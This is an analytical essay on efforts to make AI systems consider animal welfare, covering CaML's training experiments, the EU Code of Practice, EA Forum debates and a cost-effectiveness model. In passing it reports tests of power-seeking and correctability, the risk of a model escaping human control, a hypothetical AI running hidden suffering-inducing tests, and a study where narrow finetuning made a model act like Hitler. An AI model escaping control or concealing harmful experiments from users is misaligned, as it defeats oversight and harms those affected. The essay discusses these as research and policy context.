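CaML has also tried to change models' values directly. For *Alignment midtraining for animals*, it used an AI model to write roughly 3,000 documents that resembled institutional reports. They presented concern for welfare as something competent institutions practise, and described AI assistants as naturally developing empathy for non-human beings, without telling the reader to care about animals. CaML then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on these documents, and trained another copy on questions with compassionate answers.

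The first copy scored 76.8% on ANIMA and the second 40.4%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the first copy learned from about 27 times as much relevant text. Its lead also disappeared after training on 5,000 ordinary examples. In this one small model, the animal documents caused no significant change on tests of power-seeking or of the willingness to accept correction that safety researchers want. Training on them also made the model more compassionate towards humans than training on documents about urban density did.

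Some of CaML's other results are weaker than it suggests. When it trained a model to be compassionate towards all sentient beings, the number of answers that considered the wellbeing of digital minds rose from 5 in 50 to 9 in 50. CaML called this "excellent evidence" of generalisation, but chance could easily produce a difference that small.

A company that wants its model to be truthful may also not want to train it on the made-up endorsements this method uses. CaML's template picked an institution from a list and credited it with confirming the benefits of concern for welfare, and CaML found such appeals to authority especially effective.

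Stories avoid that problem, since nobody expects them to be true. In 2026 CaML and Sentient Futures ran Hyperstition for Good, a writing contest with $5,000 in prizes that closed on 5 May. A hyperstition is a fiction that helps to make itself come true. Explaining the idea in the UnchainedTV conversation, Li said that hardly anyone has written about what an AI system would do if put in charge of a factory farm, and that some research suggests models tend to act like the AI characters in the stories they are trained on. The entries can influence a model only if they pass its developer's filters for training data, and companies don't publish those filters.

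A model constitution is a more open way to set values. Anthropic's includes the welfare of animals and other sentient beings among the many things Claude should weigh when deciding how to respond. Some advocates complain that this is a single line in an 84-page document. Siobhan replies that the line's content matters more than its length. A bigger problem is that the line doesn't specify how much weight animals should get against other values, and Anima International doubts that this kind of training could convey a precise weight.

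CaML compared the two methods on copies of its small, 8-billion-parameter model. It had one copy revise its own answers to fit a constitution that favoured sentient beings, and trained the other on documents. The first scored 0.305 on the animal benchmark and the second 0.358. But a model this small can't evaluate its own answers well, so the result doesn't show how well a constitution works at a company like Anthropic.

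### The European Union's Code of Practice

Governments can ask AI companies to consider animals, whatever a company's own constitution contains. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security Chapter applies to the makers of the most advanced models. In a statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed that the chapter's duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

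Animals appear in Appendix 1.1, which gives examples such as risks to "the environment, non-human welfare, economic security, and democratic processes". Companies that sign must draw on these examples when they list the risks a model could pose. They then decide which of the listed risks are "systemic". A systemic risk must, among other things, be specific to the most advanced capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market. A company has to analyse a risk to animals, decide whether it is acceptable and reduce it if it isn't, but only if the company has decided that the risk is systemic.

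Signatories can't opt out of assessing four other risks, listed in Appendix 1.4. These are that a model could escape human control, manipulate people on a large scale, enable large cyberattacks, or help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

A model that recommends a cruel rat trap would probably not count as a systemic risk, since much weaker models can do the same. A model that found ways to keep animals alive in even harsher conditions, as Bollard fears, would be more likely to count. The Code also treats harm that is hard to reverse as a sign of systemic risk, so advocates could argue that lock-in qualifies. The chapter doesn't cover the makers of farm software unless they also build one of these advanced models.

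An earlier draft gave animals a weaker position. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) reported in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* that in March the drafters had listed "risk to non-human welfare" as an optional risk, along with threats to privacy and child sexual abuse material. The final text dropped the word "optional" but still separated these risks from the four compulsory ones.

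Accounts differ on who got animals into the Code. Li credits "a group of animal folks", mostly volunteers or people taking time out from other jobs, who attended meetings and drafted arguments during the consultation. Another advocate credits Anima International. Both accounts could be right if Anima International was part of the group.

Li calls the wording a precedent that advocates can build on, together with Article 13 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which requires the EU to pay full regard to animals' welfare when making technology policy. She says enforcing the wording will take far more work than advocates currently have the capacity for. They met almost no opposition in 2025 because the animal industries weren't paying attention to rules for frontier AI, and she doubts this will last.

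## Would animals benefit anyway, and can anyone change the outcome?

Work on benchmarks, training text and rules is worthwhile only if animals would otherwise fare badly and the work can change that. Effective altruists and AI safety readers have questioned both points. Li has replied to some of them, usually in a forum comment.

### If AGI goes well for humans

From 23 to 29 March 2026, the EA Forum held a debate week on whether AGI that goes well for humans will also go well for animals. The announced statement included the word "probably", defined as a chance of at least 70%, but the final version in EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026) left it out. Readers voted by placing an icon on a scale from disagree to agree, which confused some of them. Dickens put the chance at about 70% and wondered whether that meant he should vote in the exact middle.

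Tremlett (2026) deliberately left "AGI" and "goes well" undefined in *AGI & Animals*, the week's discussion thread. One voter took "goes well" to mean that humanity survives, and asked only whether animals would be better off than if they were extinct. Another took it to mean that AI would follow what people would want after full reflection, which the voter thought had to include animal welfare. Steven Rouk, a participant, saw a slight majority on the "disagree" side of the final chart. Votes clustered around "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree", with a large gap at "mostly agree".

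Li wrote in the same thread on 26 March, without giving a probability, that the answer depends a lot on how much control AIs end up having, on their values and reasoning, and on which humans, if any, get power.

Much of the argument that animals would benefit anyway is about meat. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, points out that a chicken has to grow a whole brain before anyone can eat it. The post argues that it would be very surprising if the best possible chair had to be able to suffer, and only a little less surprising if the best way of making meat required something that could suffer. Erich Grunewald argued similarly about prices in the debate thread. He guessed that animal meat has little room left to become cheaper or tastier, while substitutes have a lot, so at some point kindness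 to animals will cost almost nothing. He also expected AGI to give people good advice about their values. *Animals will be ok if humans are ok late to the debate* adds that if people become extremely rich and share 1% of their wealth with animals, the animals will be rich too.

Many who disagreed cited history. The growth that made people richer also produced factory farming, as Grunewald accepts. Hannah McKay argued that AGI wouldn't necessarily solve cultivated meat, in a post that the organiser placed among the top five of 18 in *Best of*, a selection from the week. Cheap meat substitutes also wouldn't help animals that people use for other things. A commenter called alene imagined owners who want to keep a dead dog as a phone app and get one they love. To develop it, an AI might copy 100,000 dogs' brains and run tests on them that the owners never see, and some of the copies might suffer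 terribly.

Wild animals are a bigger problem for the optimists, because they far outnumber farmed animals and nobody needs a substitute for them. Eckerström Liedholm, a researcher at the charity Wild Animal Initiative, focused on wild animals and put the chance of a good outcome at about 30%. Several voters feared that people would spread nature, and the suffering in it, to other planets. Even if this is unlikely, it could make the average outcome bad. For example, a 95% chance of a future worth 1 to animals and a 5% chance of one worth minus 100 give an average of about minus 4.

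Peter Wildeford distinguished two claims that people in the debate often conflated. The first is that if things go well for humans, economic growth and new technology will probably move society away from factory farming. The second is that the methods that make AI safe for humans may do nothing for animals, since an AI that learns by imitation would pick up the values people held in 2025. Li's argument requires only that the second be a serious possibility. Aidan Kankyoku thought a good outcome for animals was about 70% likely, but still wanted alignment work aimed specifically at animals because a 30% chance of failure is high. That seems right if such work can reduce the chance of failure.

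### Discounting the distant future

In *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, Lizka and West (2025) doubted that most such work can change the outcome. They spent about three days on the review after Anima International asked for advice on how advanced AI should affect animal advocacy. They divided the future into a fairly normal period and a later one that AI has transformed beyond recognition. They thought the later period could begin by 2035.

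Lizka and West give the example of a promise by McDonald's to buy only cage-free eggs. After the transformation, there might be no McDonald's, cages or eggs. An advocate should therefore count the hens the promise helps before then and treat any later benefit as roughly zero, unless there is a specific reason to think it will last. Nobody knows when the transformation will happen, so one simple method is to take off 10% for each year that passes. A campaign that helps 1,000 hens a year would then count as helping about 350 in its tenth year and 120 in its twentieth. An existing estimate of Anima International's work in Poland assumed that companies' promises would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. Lizka and West made a rough allowance for AI, which reduced the median to nine years.

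Lizka and West argue that even if the distant future could contain vast numbers of animals, a tiny chance of helping them doesn't justify a project with unpredictable effects, because it could just as easily do harm. West gave the example of a declaration of nature's rights that protects every being's genetic structure. It sounds kind to animals, but locking it in might stop anyone from breeding farmed animals that feel less pain. Similarly, an AI with firm views on how to treat hens might keep farms going after people no longer needed farms.

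One commenter listed six possible worlds for 2050 and thought the McDonald's promise could survive in three of them. Someone replied that companies had felt justified in abandoning such promises when egg prices rose 40%, so they would surely feel justified in doing so if human labour ended.

This discounting greatly weakens the word "permanent" in Li's conclusion, but it leaves an exception for lock-in. For the transformed period, Lizka and West mainly recommended looking for decisions that would be unusually hard to reverse. They mentioned the US government's purchases of surplus farm products, which could keep farms profitable even if nobody wanted the meat, and treaties that protect "historical practices". They knew of no concrete opportunity to prevent such a decision, though they hadn't searched for long. They were less keen on changing AI models' values. They thought people who were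 well placed to do this should try, preferably with broad values, but that nobody should move money to it from other promising projects. They advised against campaigns over precision livestock farming, one of Li's main interests, because new rules would take years to have any effect.

Li, who had commented on a draft of the review, replied to a donor in a comment under it. She said Sentient Futures was preparing the Warsaw wargame to see which strategies might work, and that until then it was a fairly good bet to build up people and contacts who could act quickly on a promising idea. This is fairly close to the review's advice. Lizka and West recommend "flexible" capacity and advise against mass movement building, and Li's community is small and rather hard to join.

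Jim Buhler's scepticism goes further, and Li's reply doesn't answer it. He thinks there are important considerations on both sides that nobody has thought of, and that judgments about how to weigh the known ones are no better than chance. If he is right, nobody can tell whether a larger and better-prepared movement would leave animals better or worse off. But the same argument would also rule out most other attempts to improve the distant future, including much of AI safety.

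### A lab, an action and an outcome

In April 2026 Siobhan, the former advocacy worker, made a more practical complaint in *AI and animal welfare*. Because AI reflects people's taste for cheap meat, she wrote, advocates could hope for at most "a thin layer of consideration" that would give way as soon as it conflicted with profit. She asked for one plain sentence on what a particular AI company was planning, what advocates could do to change it and how many animals would suffer less. She would rather see money go to AI that helps develop cultivated meat, for example by searching for the best mix of nutrients for growing cells.

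Li replied that Siobhan was talking about two kinds of work, applied AI and frontier AI. Applied AI means tools for one purpose, such as developing cultivated meat or replacing animal tests. Frontier AI means the most capable general models, along with the companies that build them and the rules they follow. Li's community has little money and no expertise in food science, and even experienced food scientists were losing their jobs. Governments and universities already fund meat substitutes, which have powerful opponents. Li thinks fighting bans on cultivated meat is among the most important things anyone can do for animals, but she leaves it to people who are good at it. A reader who had worked on machine learning for meat substitutes agreed that applied AI was not an easy alternative. The reader said that field's problem was even less well defined, and that it lacked the money, talent and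 data to solve one.

Li answers the charge that AI merely reflects what people want by arguing that staff at AI companies care more about animals than the average person does. She says they have already given many millions of dollars to animal welfare and might give hundreds of millions more, though the donations aren't public. Many, she says, are open to considering animals as long as it doesn't interfere with a model's capabilities, human safety or substantial profit. She sees her field's job as finding changes that meet those conditions and making them easy to adopt. The animal industries aren't yet resisting this work.

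This is a good answer to the claim that nobody at these companies will listen, but Li largely concedes the point about profit. In the chicken shed example, the roomier shed costs the farmer $3,000 a flock, so the birds won't get it through changes that leave substantial profits intact. Her approach suits the landlord with rats in the basement, who may not mind sealing the holes first. To get the chickens into the roomier shed, someone would have to pass a law or find customers who will pay more.

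Another reply, from the reader who had worked on meat substitutes, was that what people buy differs from what they value. Shoppers choose cheap eggs, but American voters have passed ballot measures to protect the hens that lay them. An AI system that helped people act on their stated values might be better for animals than the market is, but a company that sells software to farmers has no obvious reason to build one.

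Siobhan asked whether Li's field had found any changes of this kind besides the wording in the EU's Code of Practice. "Nothing as concrete," Li answered. She mentioned conversations that had changed some people's minds, and said she hoped to include animals in the safety rules for self-driving cars.

That left field building, which Li defended mainly by pointing to the field's limited capacity. She had often tried to reach a wider audience and found it slow, whereas a well-run conference brings together people who already understand the subject and go on to make a film or write a book. She compared it to letting the grass grow before inviting people to play in the park. Demand still exceeded supply, even though Sentient Futures had roughly doubled the places on its course since the autumn. About 40 groups were finishing projects in its incubator. Li said the time to work on publicity would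 be if interest dried up.

Siobhan accepted this as a description of what Sentient Futures does, but asked how a problem could be so urgent when the response was so "upstream and preparatory". Li did not answer in the thread.

Her best answer is probably the Code of Practice. The consultation was short, and nobody could have built a network of informed volunteers after it opened. If such chances come without warning, preparing for them is urgent. But this justifies field building only until a network exists, and only if its members notice the next chance. *The state of the AIxAnimals field* acknowledges that putting community building before concrete projects has confused people about the point, and describes the field as "very much behind" and now correcting course. Funders had pooled $300,000 for training, field building and research, and another funder had announced a round of $2 million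 to $4 million for animal welfare.

Some of the new projects are closer to what Siobhan wanted. The day before her post, the Falcon Fund launched to support work on AI and animals. One of its priorities is a watchdog that would find out how companies use AI on farms, in animal research and in wildlife management. It is hard to write her sentence without that information.

### Animals or alignment in general

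Li referred Siobhan to Dickens's *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general*, published on 24 March 2026, for a figure on whether the work is worth funding. It compares a dollar spent on getting AI to care about animals with a dollar spent on alignment in general, which Dickens defines as getting a superintelligence to pursue any goal at all without killing everyone. Siobhan called it careful but noted that it doesn't specify what either kind of work involves.

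| Input | Dickens's value |
|---|---|
| *r*: how many times cheaper the animal problem is to solve | 3 to 30 |
| *m*: how much a dollar on the animal problem is worth once it attracts other people and money | 1 to 10 |
| *p*: chance that someone solves alignment in general | 12% |
| *q*: chance that aligned AI is good for animals without special effort | 70% |
| *b*: how bad a bad future is for animals, if a good one is worth 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |

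Dickens chose *r* and *m* by intuition. The 12% comes from a separate model of how much alignment will cost and how much people will spend on it. He published the main model as code, but its logic fits in one formula for how much more a dollar on the animal problem does for animals:

*r* × *m* × *p* × (1 − *q*) × (1 + *b*) ÷ (*q* − (1 − *q*) × *b*)

The formula includes *p* because work on the animal problem helps only if someone also solves alignment, and 1 − *q* because it helps only if aligned AI would otherwise have been bad for animals. When both conditions hold, the work turns a future worth −*b* into one worth 1, a gain of 1 + *b*. The part after the division sign is the average effect that solving alignment would have on animals without special effort.

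The averages of Dickens's three ranges are about 12.1 for *r*, 4.04 for *m* and 0.04 for *b*. With these, the formula gives 2.7, which is also his result. His 90% range runs from 0.34 to 7.9, so he calls the choice a close one. Changing one input at a time shows how fragile the 2.7 is:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 |
| *m* = 1, no field-building effect | 0.66 |
| *q* = 90% | 0.68 |
| *q* = 30% | 16 |
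| *p* = 90% | 20 |
| *b* = 1 | 8.8 |

Dickens considers *b* the biggest uncertainty. He assumed that the good in a good future would far outweigh the bad in a bad one, but he says someone who expects wild animals to suffer across the universe could reasonably put *b* at 100 or more. If *b* is above about 2.3, the part after the division sign is negative, which means solving alignment would make things worse for animals on average unless someone also solved the animal problem.

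The debate week was about the value of *q*, and using Eckerström Liedholm's 30% for wild animals would raise the result about sixfold. Dickens himself was wavering. The day after the estimate appeared, he published *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings*, in which he worried that writing values into models through constitutions would lock those values in. People who are optimistic about human survival also get a high figure. *Reflections on AI Safety vs. AI x Animals without a clear conclusion* describes someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that AI goes well for humans but fears that it will still go badly for animals. That person might sensibly leave the remaining 10% risk to AI safety researchers.

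Li's argument, though, depends most on *m*. If *m* is below about 1.5, general alignment work does more for animals than work on the animal problem. The estimate she recommends therefore supports her argument only if money spent now attracts a good deal more money, and Siobhan wanted evidence that it does.

Dickens also drew a different conclusion from Li's. He already thought that campaigning to pause AI development was better than funding more alignment research. Because his comparison put animal work only slightly ahead of that research, he concluded that the pause campaign was probably better than both. The comparison also leaves out the benefits of alignment for humans, so anyone who cares about people as well as animals would need to rate general alignment higher than it does.

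The LessWrong post goes further and argues that humans will probably matter most even to someone who counts all suffering equally. The worst futures its author can imagine are ones where someone deliberately tortures huge numbers of people, which would be worse than the incidental suffering of animals in a universe full of rainforests. The post also claims that a future of flourishing humans with hardly any animals, and no animal suffering, would be at least 90% as good as one where animals flourished too. It adds that AI safety researchers already care about animals, so advocates have little need to convert them.

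Commenters disputed the last point. One cited Yudkowsky, who is highly confident that animals have no moral standing. Another applied the 90% argument to humans, asking how a superintelligent machine would rate a future full of flourishing machines and almost no humans. If the machine rated that future at 90% and thought it slightly safer, humans would be in the position the post assigns to animals. This shows why people might not want AI to learn to reason that way about weaker beings, though it doesn't show that the 90% figure is wrong.

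The post gives AI safety researchers a reason to work on animals even if humans matter more. If customers' complaints lead companies to train models not to care about animals, this may also affect how the models behave in other areas, because narrow training can change a model's character in unexpected ways. In one experiment the post cites, researchers trained a model on 90 statements about its life, such as having moved to Munich at 24 and owning a German Shepherd, and the model began to act like Hitler. A model trained to ignore suffering in pigs might similarly learn to go along with whatever most people accept. Researchers could test this now by training a model to be indifferent to animals and seeing what else changes.
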